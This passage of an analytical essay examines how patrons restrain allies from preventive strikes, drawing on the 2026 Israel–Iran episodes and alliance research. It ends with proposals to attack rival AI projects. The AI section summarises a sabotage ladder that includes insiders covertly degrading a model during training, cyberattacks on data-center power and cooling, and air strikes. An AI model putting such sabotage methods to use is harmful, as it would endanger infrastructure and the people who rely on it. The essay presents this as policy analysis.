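Israel then prepared its biggest attack on Iran since April. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli sources fear Trump's green light to attacking Iran might never come* says the plan involved about 50 aircraft and a wide range of targets. Freiberg, in *Netanyahu called off major Iran strike*, cites a Channel 12 report that Netanyahu approved the operation at about 4:30 p.m. and that Trump called shortly afterward, while crews were preparing for takeoff. The Jerusalem Post says the approval process was only about to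 begin. In both accounts, Netanyahu called off the attack after speaking to Trump.

Trump pressured Israel by threatening to leave it without American support. He told Axios that he had warned Netanyahu he would be on his own "very soon". Trump did not say what he would withhold, which could have included help against missiles, diplomatic support, or American participation if the fighting grew into a full war.

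Accounts also differ on whether Trump first gave this warning on Sunday or Monday. If he first gave it on Monday, a polite request failed on Sunday and an explicit threat worked a day later, which supports the emphasis Pressman's thesis places on clear communication. If he had already given it on Sunday, the same threat failed the first time, and something else must have changed by Monday.

Trump said that Tehran had sent word on Monday that it would stop firing if Israel did the same, and Netanyahu agreed to stand down only as long as Iran did not attack. In public, Netanyahu said that the fire had halted because Iran had stopped attacking. That explanation clearly served his interests, but a strike by 50 aircraft would also have been hard to justify as retaliation once the missiles had stopped. Some of the Israeli officials involved wanted more than retaliation. According to Israel National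 News' *The jets were waiting* (2026), they saw the cancellation as a missed chance to make significant gains against Iran, and the White House feared that Netanyahu was trying to wreck the negotiations.

Channel 12's sources disagreed about whether Trump had given Netanyahu an order or reached an understanding with him. Itamar Ben Gvir, the far-right national security minister, wanted to resist American pressure. Netanyahu replied that Trump was still withholding Iran's frozen funds and keeping pressure on Tehran, and asked, "Why should we pick a fight with him?" The army chief, Eyal Zamir, told ministers that Israel could sustain an intense campaign by itself, but that preserving the alliance was one of its goals and another joint campaign was very possible. The threat to leave Israel alone therefore put at risk American help in future wars as well as in that day's defense. On Tuesday,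 however, Netanyahu told the security cabinet that Israel "may have to strike without American backing".

The alternative Trump offered on Sunday lasted only until Thursday, when he canceled American strikes planned for that evening and announced a draft memorandum with Iran. Israel Herald's *Netanyahu not warned in advance* says the memorandum would reportedly extend the cease-fire, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and begin new talks on Iran's nuclear program. Netanyahu had urged Trump to carry out the strikes, and learned of the cancellation only when it became public. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump calls Benjamin Netanyahu, said 'it's time to end this war'* also describes him as caught off guard. Crissy (2026) reports in *Everything depends on Trump* that by August American jets were bombing Iran again, this time without Israel, and that Israeli leaders learned from one of Trump's posts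 that he had called off a major attack. An ally that gives up its own attack because its patron may attack later cannot control whether the patron does.

### The November request

Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the 27 October election, and he stayed on as caretaker while Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, tried to form a government. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's request to launch Israeli strike on Iran* notes earlier reports that Trump had opposed Netanyahu's plans for new strikes in October, before the American midterm elections. In November Netanyahu reportedly pressed Washington to join an Israeli air campaign lasting several days.

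By the end of the month Netanyahu was asking for less. The Associated Press reported on 30 November that he had sought American permission for Israel to strike alone, and had asked the United States to help defend Israel against any counterattack. The administration discouraged the strike, and Netanyahu backed off. One official said Israel had been "a step away" from launching it that week. The report does not describe a formal refusal, but Trump had said on the record the evening before that he had not given a green light. He told Ravid (2026), in *Trump to Axios*, that Israel should settle who its government was before attacking Iran.

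The proposed strike was largely preventive. Netanyahu said that Iran was trying to develop chemical weapons, and Trump doubted that the threat was imminent. Trump also said that a key target of any attack would be Pickaxe Mountain, where both governments suspect that Iran is building a nuclear site deep underground. The strike would have reopened a war that had never properly ended, whereas the raids of 1981 and 2007 came during relative calm.

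Netanyahu's window was closing too, in his case because Democrats had won control of Congress and would take their seats in January. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu criticizes Trump's delay in Iran strike decision*, he told his security cabinet on 30 November that every day Trump put off a decision was effectively a decision not to strike. Trump had said he would wait until the new year, and Central Command had orders to be ready to resume major operations. As in June, the prospect of an American attack gave Netanyahu a reason to wait, though by then he had seen Trump call off several.

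### Defense against the counterattack

Israel had the aircraft and weapons for the November strike and was offering to fly it alone, so Washington could not stop it by withholding transport, as it had with Chiang. But Washington could decline to help shoot down the missiles that Iran would fire in reply. Promising missile defense before the attack would have created moral hazard, because Israel would have decided whether to strike knowing that American interceptors would reduce the damage from Iran's retaliation. By withholding the promise, Washington could make the attack more dangerous for Israel without blocking its planes, as it had done over Iraq in 1991.

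The threat of being left undefended carried weight because Israel had recent experience of what an Iranian counterattack involved.

The lever's main weakness is credibility. In June American forces helped to intercept Iranian missiles within hours of an Israeli attack that Trump says he had asked Netanyahu not to make. An Israeli leader could reasonably expect the same help again, since any president would find it hard to stand by while missiles fell on Tel Aviv. Iran had also attacked American allies in the Gulf after the February strikes, so American forces might have had to fight Iran even if Trump had promised Israel nothing, which is another example of Snyder's indirect dependence.

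An American official also told Ravid that if Netanyahu struck without approval, it would be "the end of his relationship with President Trump". This threat was easier to believe because Trump could carry it out without leaving any Israeli city undefended. Losing that relationship would also have hurt Netanyahu personally, at a time when he was presenting himself as the man who could finish the war with Iran.

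### Other governments and domestic politics

Other states worked to restrain Israel through Washington. Trump said that five countries in the region asked him in June to press Netanyahu to stop. All five were involved in mediating between the United States and Iran, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to Benjamin Netanyahu*. The Associated Press reported that American allies in the region lobbied around the clock in November against a strike, and that European officials joined them because they feared a winter spike in energy prices. The reports do not name the governments, but the Gulf states had the clearest reason to object, since Iran had attacked them in the last round. They had much less influence over Israel than Trump did, so it made sense to lobby him.

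It is hard to tell how much this lobbying mattered, because Trump had reasons of his own. The war was unpopular in the United States, and Democrats had won the midterms partly by attacking his handling of it. Netanyahu had the opposite incentive, since renewed fighting could have helped him form an emergency government and stay in office. According to Ravid's sources, he told Eisenkot that he was ready to hand over the premiership in a power-sharing government, but only after he had finished the job with Iran. In June, an American official had said that Netanyahu needed the war to continue in order to survive politically, while Trump needed it to end. But that is an outsider's judgment, and Netanyahu, who had pushed for American military action against Iran for decades, might have wanted this strike even with a secure majority.

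Netanyahu's office dismissed the Associated Press report as "fake news", according to The Jerusalem Post on 1 December. Netanyahu had good reason to deny that he needed permission. In June 2026 he had insisted that he only informed Trump before the 2025 attack and did not seek approval, as Fox (2026) reports in *Netanyahu says informed Trump of Iran strike, didn’t seek approval*. But the AP report's main sources, two anonymous officials from Middle Eastern countries, had interests too. One had worked directly to prevent the strike and the other had been briefed on those efforts, so they may have exaggerated how close Israel came to attacking and how much their diplomacy achieved.

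Trump's remarks show that Netanyahu had been making a case against Iran and did not have Trump's approval, but they do not confirm the request for missile defense or that an attack was days away. Trump had also misled the public the day before the February attack, when he said he had made no decision although he had already ordered the strikes. Two American officials told Ravid that this time he meant what he said.

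Even if the report is accurate, American resistance may not have been what stopped Netanyahu. One American official thought he might be trying to draw Trump back into the war, in which case the plan to strike alone may have been partly a bargaining position. He also faced opposition at home. Eisenkot had told him on 29 November that he would oppose any attack by the outgoing government unless it was part of a wider American operation.

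## Whether alliances restrain on average

Historians know most about the disputes between allies that came close to war, so even a long list of cases cannot show how often alliances restrain their members. Political scientists have tried to find out with formal models and data on hundreds of crises and treaties. Most of these studies examine how a state responds when another state threatens it. A few examine which allied states start conflicts, but they do not separate preventive attacks from other kinds.

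### A model of advice to concede

Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, model a crisis involving a challenger, its target and the target's ally. The challenger demands a share of something in dispute, such as a piece of territory. The ally advises the target to concede or to resist, and the target then decides. If the target resists after its ally advised it to concede, it has to fight alone and damages an alliance it may need later.

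The target's choice depends on four quantities:

- p, its chance of winning alone
- c, the cost of the war
- v, the value of everything in dispute
- k, the cost of damaging the alliance

If the target concedes, it keeps (1 − x)v. If it fights alone, it can expect pv − c − k on average. It therefore accepts the demand when

x ≤ (1 − p) + (c + k)/v

Suppose the target has a 40 percent chance of winning and would suffer losses from a war equal to a tenth of what is in dispute. If defying its ally did it no harm, the target would give up as much as 0.6 + 0.1, or 70 percent of the stake, to avoid war. If defiance also damaged the alliance, and the target counted that as a loss of another fifth of the stake, it would give up as much as 90 percent. The target would concede more in the second case even though its military prospects are the same.

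An ally that promises to fight has the opposite effect. If its help raised the target's chance of winning to 70 percent, the target would accept a loss of no more than 40 percent. The same alliance can therefore make a state more willing either to fight or to back down, depending on what the ally advises. Fang and her co-authors show that alliances also affect the challenger's demand, because a challenger that expects the ally to fight has reason to ask for less.

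The alliance matters less as the stake grows, because the formula divides k by v. Throughout the table, war brings a loss of 10 units, damaging the alliance brings a loss of 20, and the target has a 40 percent chance of winning.

| Value of the stake (v) | Largest acceptable demand if k = 0 | Largest acceptable demand if k = 20 | Difference the alliance makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
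| 200 | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| 400 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 5 points |

A patron's threat to end the alliance would restrain an ally in a minor border dispute, but it may hardly matter to a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Menachem Begin believed in 1981 that the Iraqi reactor endangered Israel's survival.

### From conceding to attacking

The model is about giving in to a demand, whereas a hawkish ally wants to attack. The same reasoning can be adapted to its choice. Let p now be the chance that the attack succeeds, and let w be the share of the stake that the ally expects to keep if it waits. It holds back when wv is at least pv − c − k, which means that the damage to the alliance must satisfy

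k ≥ (p − w)v − c

Suppose the stake is worth 100, the ally would suffer losses of 10 in an attack with an 80 percent chance of success, and it expects to keep half the stake if it waits. The patron can then restrain it with a penalty of at least 20 for defiance. If the stake is worth 200, the penalty must be at least 50. The patron can also make waiting more attractive by offering another way to deal with the threat. With the stake at 100, an alternative that raised the share the ally expects to keep from 50 to 60 percent would halve the necessary penalty to 10. This fits Pressman's argument that a patron may need to offer such an alternative.

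The attacker's position is quite different from the target's in other ways. A challenger can reduce its demand until the target accepts it, but a rival that is growing stronger may have made no demand. The rival could promise not to use its future strength, but the hawkish ally would have little reason to believe the promise. Time also matters more, because an ally considering a preventive attack expects w to fall each month, so a penalty large enough today may be too small next year.

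The model also lets the target's ally speak before the decision. Washington had no chance to do so just before the Suez invasion, because its allies hid the plan. And losing the patron's help lowers the chance of success much less in a short air raid than in a long war. Evidence that allies can persuade a threatened state to concede is therefore weak evidence that they can stop a preventive strike.

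### The effect of a powerful ally

Fang and her co-authors tested their theory on data about militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The results supported their prediction that a target is more likely to concede if it values its alliance highly. Any such test is difficult because nobody can observe how much a government values an alliance. Researchers often use the ally's share of the two states' combined military and economic strength instead. But a stronger ally gives the target more reason to concede, because losing that ally would do more harm, and also more reason to fight, because the ally would be more useful in a war.

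Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, argues that many militarized disputes never become serious enough to require a response. The study therefore uses only international crises, in which a state faces a threat to its basic values, has little time to respond and runs a high risk of fighting. The main sample has 792 observations from 1918 to 2016, each recording how one state handled one crisis. Hwang counts threats, displays of force and the use of force as military responses, and compares them with peaceful responses such as negotiation and mediation.

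The hypothesis is that a weaker state responds militarily less often if it has a defense pact with a major power. Initial tests gave this hypothesis little support. States with a major-power ally did respond militarily less often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Hwang controlled for having any defense pact or compared only states that had one.

Hwang then used a two-stage model to try to correct for the fact that crises are not a random sample of relations between states. The data had 169,916 observations, each covering a pair of states in one year, and 651 of them matched a crisis. The first stage estimates how likely each pair was to have a crisis, and the second uses that estimate in analyzing the response. In this model, a major-power ally did make a military response less likely, even among states that all had defense pacts.

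To measure the effect, Hwang ranked states on a three-step scale: no defense pact, a pact without a major power, and a pact with one. In the sample of 792, having a pact lowered the predicted probability of a military response by 12.1 percentage points, and having a pact with a major power lowered it by another 13.1 points. In the two-stage model, the reductions were 10.8 and 20.5 points.

These effects are large, but they depend on choices of method. Using a single scale can partly determine the result, because it tends to assume that moving from the second step to the third matters about as much as moving from the first to the second. The two-stage model also uses a different sample, which excludes crises after 2011 and any crisis after the first between the same two states in a year. Hwang found no statistically significant sign of the selection bias the model is designed to correct, so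 the different sample may explain part of the stronger result.

Hwang found that having a major-power ally had an effect only during the Cold War, not in 1918–1945 or 1991–2011. Hwang's explanation is that a weak state in a world of two blocs had no other patron to turn to, so it could not risk losing the one it had. South Korea in 1968 fits this account. After 1990, a state's own strength relative to its opponent began to significantly predict a military response. However, splitting the data into three periods leaves fewer crises in each, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Hwang also suggests that rivalry between the United States and China could bring the Cold War pattern back.

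Two features of Hwang's data limit how far the results apply to the cases described earlier. Hwang counts only written defense pacts as alliances, and Israel has no such treaty with the United States, so the measured effect does not include American pressure on Israel in 1973, 1991 or 2026. Hwang also classifies responses only as military or peaceful, which misses partial restraint. Hwang cites Yeonpyeong in 2010 as an example of American influence, but South Korea's return fire counts as a military response under this definition, even if American officials prevented air strikes.

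Hwang acknowledges that escalation involves more than a military response, and that allies also restrain arms programs, including nuclear ones, and provocations before a crisis. Allies sometimes do this by mediating, and Hwang notes that they have been among the most active mediators in history. Christopher Gelpi's earlier work on great-power mediation also treats alliances as a way to control their members. On that view, a mediator allied with one side may achieve more than a neutral one because it can threaten to withhold support.

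### Promises that embolden

Other researchers have found that some alliances make their members more aggressive. In their data, the terms of the promise matter a great deal. *Unpacking Alliances* (Benson 2011) sorts 319 alliance commitments made between 1816 and 2000 by their purpose and by what would oblige the allies to help. Some were meant to deter an adversary from changing the status quo, while others were "compellent", meaning that the allies wanted to force a change themselves.

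Unconditional compellent pacts had by far the strongest link to conflict. In one such pact, the Pact of Steel of 1939, Germany and Italy promised to support each other in any war, whoever started it. A state with this kind of pact had about a 2.2 percent chance of starting a militarized dispute with a particular other state in a given year, 249 percent higher than the 0.63 percent chance for a state with no alliance. Such disputes were still rare, however, and only 33 of the 319 commitments were of this kind.

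Benson found no similar increase when the allies had agreed to use force only if their opponent refused a specific demand. Britain and France made such an agreement in 1832 to get Dutch troops out of Belgium. This suggests that the danger comes more from one ally giving another an open-ended promise than from allies agreeing to use force.

Promises to defend an ally only if it was attacked were the most common kind, and they reduced the protected state's chance of becoming a target by 18 percent. Pacts that allowed members to strike first against a perceived threat were associated with 25 percent more disputes started against those members, possibly because an adversary that expects a pre-emptive strike has an incentive to move first. A coalition that openly reserves the right to strike early could face the same problem.

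Benson puts the 1954 treaty between the United States and Taiwan in a separate group because its reference to "constitutional processes" left some doubt about whether Washington would fight. He found that such pacts had no clear overall effect on attacks against their members. The example also shows that a study of treaty texts could easily miss restraint, since the clause requiring American consent to a Nationalist offensive was in an exchange of notes, not in the treaty.

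*Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray 2013) comes closest to testing whether alliances encourage a hawkish ally to attack. It studies "revisionist" states, which want a larger share of something in dispute than they already have. Those with an unconditional promise of help were more likely to start a militarized conflict than those with a conditional promise or none. An earlier study by Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds found that defense pacts did not make their members more aggressive. Benson and his co-authors argue that it missed the effect because it grouped treaties designed to restrain an ally with other treaties.

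This is good evidence for conditions like the one Bismarck attached to German help in the 1880s. But the paper notes that unconditional pacts tend to arise when some members want their partners to be free to provoke the enemy. In such cases the patron may already accept the risk of war, as Germany did in 1914, and would not want to enforce a condition even if the treaty had one.

The focus on revisionist states may also leave out some governments that plan preventive attacks, since they often want to keep an advantage they already have. Chiang Kai-shek and Syngman Rhee were plainly revisionist, because both wanted territory they did not hold. Israel, by contrast, bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors to stay the only nuclear-armed state in its region, and gained no territory.

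### Nuclear protection

Narang and Mehta (2019), in *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, examined crises between 1950 and 2000 and found no evidence that a patron's promise of nuclear protection raised the risk of war, or even of lower-level violence on both sides. Such a promise is among the strongest a patron can make, so one might expect it to produce the most reckless allies. Narang and Mehta did find that opponents gave more concessions to states under a nuclear umbrella. They suggest that moral hazard exists but mostly affects the terms of a settlement, because an opponent facing a bolder adversary would rather concede something than fight.

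The finding is reassuring for ordinary disputes but less so for preventive ones. A state can end a quarrel over fishing rights or a border by giving something up. An adversary that fears what the state will be able to do in five years is harder to satisfy, because the obvious concession is to abandon the program that causes the fear. Saddam Hussein did not make that concession to Israel, and Bashar al-Assad would not even admit that Syria had a reactor.

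Bolder allies may help to keep the peace. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (2014), Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that a state backed by an ally's resources is more willing to fight back, and that an aggressor who knows this may decide not to start a crisis. A patron that removed all moral hazard could therefore make its ally easier to attack.

Mehta (2023) argues in *The Patron's Dilemma* that nuclear patrons face the trade-off Snyder described for alliances in general, because making an ally less reckless means making the promise to defend it somewhat uncertain. According to General Bonesteel, however, uncertainty made President Park more reckless in 1968.

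### How often allies have dragged the United States into war

If emboldened allies were common and patrons could not control them, the United States should often have been drawn into its allies' wars. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley 2015) examines how far alliance commitments caused each American military conflict since 1948. Over 65 years, when the United States had more than 60 formal allies, it finds only five possible cases of alliances drawing the country into a conflict: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Beckley thinks even these had other important causes.

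Beckley also found at least seven cases in which the United States backed out of a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking someone else, or did both. In at least four others, alliances kept the United States from escalating. American leaders were often keener to intervene than their allies and had to talk them into joining.

RAND's list also includes Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait, but it adds the wars in Korea and Libya and omits Bosnia and Kosovo. The lists differ partly because it is hard to separate an obligation from an interest. American leaders may fight for an ally because a treaty binds them, because they worry about their reputation for keeping promises, or because they have come to see the ally's interests as their own. RAND counts the last two as ways an alliance can entangle the United States, and judges that researchers still know too little about how common they are.

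The small number of entanglements does not show that Washington usually stopped its allies from attacking, because it could have let an ally attack and stayed out of the fighting. Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007, for example, would not count as entanglements, because neither drew the United States into a war. Counting the wars a patron joined therefore measures how well it protected itself rather than how well it restrained its ally.

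### The crises that never happened

Beckley acknowledges a problem that affects nearly all of this research. He studied conflicts, so he could not properly count the cases in which restraint had kept the peace. When a patron talks its ally out of an attack early and in private, there may be no threat, troop movement or crisis to record.

Studying only crises can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten states with a strong patron consider attacking a rival. The patron quietly dissuades seven. The other three provoke crises, and two attack. Ten similar states without a patron also consider attacking. All ten provoke crises, and six attack. A researcher who looks only at crises will find that 67 percent of the allied states attacked, compared with 60 percent of the others, and may conclude that patrons make war slightly more likely. In fact, the patron reduced the share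 of states that attacked from 60 percent to 20 percent.

Hwang tries to deal with this by using a two-stage model that includes the many years in which a pair of states had no crisis. But the model cannot distinguish a year in which nobody wanted to attack from a year in which a patron talked its ally out of attacking. Such models work best when some factor affects whether a crisis begins but not how a state responds once it has begun. Hwang uses security agreements between the two opponents as that factor. This choice is open to question, because states that have signed an agreement with each other might also handle a crisis more gently.

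Bias can also come from the way states choose their allies. Washington sought control over Rhee and Chiang because it thought they might start wars. Comparing states like theirs with states that nobody worried about would make American alliances look more dangerous than they were. Two governments that already intend to fight may also sign an unconditional pact beforehand, as Germany and Italy did in 1939. The pact then appears to cause a war that one of them was planning anyway. Benson mentions this kind of selection as a possible reason the links between alliances and conflict are hard to interpret.

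A count of invasions misses cases where a patron may have prevented one. Historians can find some of these cases in archives, such as the American effort to steer Chiang away from an invasion in 1962, but they must then judge whether he would have invaded if the Americans had said nothing.

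## Proposals to strike AI projects, and how such a strike would differ

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it. The case for expecting such an attack rests on the fear that the first state to build far more capable AI would gain a permanent lead. An attack for that reason would be preventive, because the rival would not yet have the AI the attacker feared.

A small lead in AI might grow because the leader's better systems would speed up its work on the next ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says that if one country alone developed advanced AI, other governments might fear new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and highly skilled interference in their politics. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one state get its way on everything important and stay in that position indefinitely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy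 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that expecting a lasting lead is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race.

Nuclear weapons give good reason to doubt that any lead in AI would be so decisive. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that military AI would not protect a country from an adversary's nuclear arsenal as long as warheads are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. A single successful launch could do intolerable harm. If hiding and launching warheads remain easier, China could fall behind the United States in AI and still deter an American attack, so it would have much less reason to strike an AI project.

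But governments act on what they fear, and Patell and Guest argue that a rival might attack even if a decisive advantage turned out to be impossible. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't prevent the leading state from losing control of its own AI. And a hawkish ally without nuclear weapons would have to trust its patron's arsenal to protect it. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes an attack by a nuclear power less likely, but it may not reassure that power's allies.

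### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival that tries on its own to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They will do so for fear that the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state knows that its own project would probably be sabotaged, so it has less reason to race.

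The paper describes a series of escalating attacks. A state would begin with espionage to learn what to target. It could then use insiders or hackers to degrade a rival's model during training, so that the model performed poorly for no apparent reason. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missile or air strikes on data centers, although, according to the paper, "kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary". Building data centers underground would probably not protect the rival either, because it would take years longer and leave the site exposed to insiders and hackers.

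Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the ladder to assassinations of researchers and to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a country. He also estimates how likely the theory is to hold, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker:

- He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70 percent.
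- If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
- If it did both, he gives about a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down.

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The first two alone give 42 percent, which leaves about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States carries on anyway. These are one researcher's judgments, but they illustrate that attacks could be more likely than the stable deterrence they are supposed to produce. Delaney also treats each country as a single decision-maker, so his estimate leaves out allies who disagree about when to strike.

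### The Stokes report

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, raises the possibility of an American attack on Chinese AI. Stokes is a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His report assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

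Stokes doubts that whoever builds AGI first wins. A state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and he writes that this could sometimes be unworkable. AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. He also doubts that AGI is as central a goal for China's AI developers as it is for Silicon Valley's.

Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. A preventive attack would be most tempting in the second phase, but he warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe AGI arriving.

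In the CNAS report, Stokes recommends that American officials hold an exercise to work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. Such an exercise could just as easily persuade them that an attack would be a mistake. Stokes also wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI, discuss its possible emergence with allies and China, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

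Press coverage focused on the military option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a call to prepare for bombing Chinese data centers. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes himself as saying that the military option would be the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reports that the arms analyst William Hartung called the idea reckless, and that Chinese state media compared attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

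### Data centers hit in wartime

Data centers have already been physically attacked in wars fought over other things. In March 2026, while Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attack, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The attacks also disrupted cloud services in the region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

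Four years earlier, at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia hit a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile. Ukraine kept its government running partly by moving data to cloud services in other countries.

These were wartime attacks on computing services, not attempts to stop an AI project, but they are still useful evidence about the targets. A data center is a large, fixed building that needs constant power and cooling, and fairly cheap weapons can disable one if the attacker is close enough. But many of its users can carry on if they have copies of their data and somewhere else to run their software.

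### How a strike would compare with earlier attacks

An ally might not need its patron's equipment to attack an AI project. Taiwan could not reach China's nuclear sites in 1963 without American transport planes, but Israel flew to Iraq in 1981 in jets it already owned. Hackers or a few hired saboteurs could damage a data center without any aircraft. Bombing one deep inside China or the United States would be much harder, and few of either country's allies could do it alone. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home territory, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A project in a smaller country would be easier to reach.

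The ally might still depend on its patron for intelligence. A data center training a dangerous model may look much like one that serves an online shop, whereas a reactor is a distinctive building. The attacker would need to know which site mattered and how far the work had progressed. In 1991, without American satellite photographs, Israel had little idea where to find Iraq's missile launchers.

Secrecy would be easier than in most of the historical cases. Britain and France hid their plan for Suez from Washington for about two weeks, but they could not hide the invasion itself. A cyberattack can stay hidden even after it happens. If hackers degraded a training run, the developers might blame their own methods, and the attacker's patron might never learn of the attack. The closest precedent is South Korea's covert raids on the North in 1967, which continued after American officials objected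 and which Washington preferred not to prove. An ally could not conceal a missile strike, but it could still keep the date secret, as Israel did in both reactor raids.

The deadline for a strike would be much harder to identify. In 1981 Menachem Begin could point to the coming delivery of reactor fuel, and American officials accepted that the reactor might start within weeks. AI development has no agreed equivalent. Delaney considers the point at which AI systems begin to speed up their own development as a possible deadline, but finds that this too would be gradual. A state could also add computing power in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack.

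This uncertainty could make a hawkish ally easier or harder to restrain. Without a deadline, the ally would struggle to prove that it had to act now, and its patron could ask for better evidence, as Kennedy did with Taiwan. But the patron could not prove that there was still time, and an ally that feared missing the last chance might attack early. Delaney thinks that change over months or years would give a rival time to respond, while a sudden breakthrough might not. A sudden breakthrough would also leave allies very little time to consult.

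The damage from a strike might not last if the project had already copied its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Even if the strike destroyed the project's computers, anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips could run the model elsewhere. The researchers would probably also keep their methods, just as Iraq kept its nuclear scientists after the 1981 raid and gave them more money.

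Chips are hard to replace, however, and Delaney notes that computing power is still very centralized. A project that lost its largest data center might keep its best model but be unable to train the next one for months. A strike before or during training would probably set the project back more than a strike after the model was finished, which gives an attacker another reason not to wait. The effects of covert tampering could outlast those of bombing in one respect, because every copy of a corrupted model would carry the same flaw until someone found it. Even an unproved claim of tampering might stop the victim from trusting the model with military work.

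Instead of attacking, a state that fears falling behind might steal the weights and run the model itself, whereas Israel could not have removed the danger of Iraq's reactor by copying it. But a state with few chips might remain far behind even with the weights, and a second copy would not reassure a government that feared losing control of the AI.

A strike on a leading AI project would differ from the historical cases most in the retaliation it could provoke. Iraq was already fighting Iran when Israel struck it in 1981, and Syria did not strike back when Israel attacked it in 2007. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, also have nuclear weapons. Either might regard an attack on its data centers as an attack on its economy and armed forces, which increasingly depend on them. A hawkish ally that struck either country would need its patron's protection far more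 than Israel did against Iraq. The patron could also expect some retaliation against its own territory or forces, especially if the victim assumed that the patron had approved the attack.

Cyberattacks would probably provoke a milder response, since states already regularly carry them out against each other. They are also the attacks an ally could most easily carry out with its own resources and hide from its patron. The patron would therefore have the most influence over a missile strike and the least over covert sabotage. The victim might still answer sabotage with something worse, and the patron might first learn of its ally's attack when the retaliation began.

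### Lowering the motive to attack

The state building the AI can also make an attack less likely by reassuring its rivals. Patell and Guest call this "restraint", meaning that a state limits its own behavior, not that it holds back an ally. They ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their independence, even if it could.

Their model has two states. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage and knows whether it intends to exploit it. State B does not know, and must choose between a preventive war, which would cost it c, and waiting, which would cost it a larger amount V if A turned out to be aggressive. Let r be B's estimate of the chance that A is restrained. B prefers to wait when

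(1 − r)V ≤ c

Suppose V is 100 and c is 30. B will wait only if it thinks there is at least a 70 percent chance that A is restrained. In the model, A is certain to gain the advantage. If B instead thinks A has only a 50 percent chance of gaining it, B's expected loss from waiting is halved, and a 40 percent chance that A is restrained is enough for B to wait. This is why Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when a rival is unsure what AI will make possible.

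Raising r is difficult because an aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one. It would also spend money on gestures of goodwill, since it would have more to gain from avoiding a war until its AI was ready. A promise is believable only if the state would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by exploiting its advantage, and that gain could be enormous. AI could also make the state so powerful that foreign anger no longer mattered to it. And a new government might not share the intentions of the one that made the promise.

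Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could have a bigger role in decisions to strike first. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. Patell and Guest admit that losing the chips might matter little to an AI-rich country, or that it might take them back by force. Some measures could also backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might suggest that such weapons were close.

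Each member of a coalition has to be reassured separately. With the numbers above and a 50 percent chance of a decisive advantage, a patron that put r at 60 percent would expect to lose 20 by waiting and would hold back. An ally that put r at 30 percent would expect to lose 35 by waiting, more than the 30 it would lose in a war, and would want to attack. The two could agree about the technology and the losses from a war but still disagree about whether to strike, because the ally trusted the rival less.

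## Which levers would work on a coalition member set on striking an AI project

No published study appears to examine how allies would restrain one another from attacking an AI project. The closest is a footnote by the political scientist Karl Mueller in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Mueller suggests that a multinational AI effort that excluded China might still reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate Washington.

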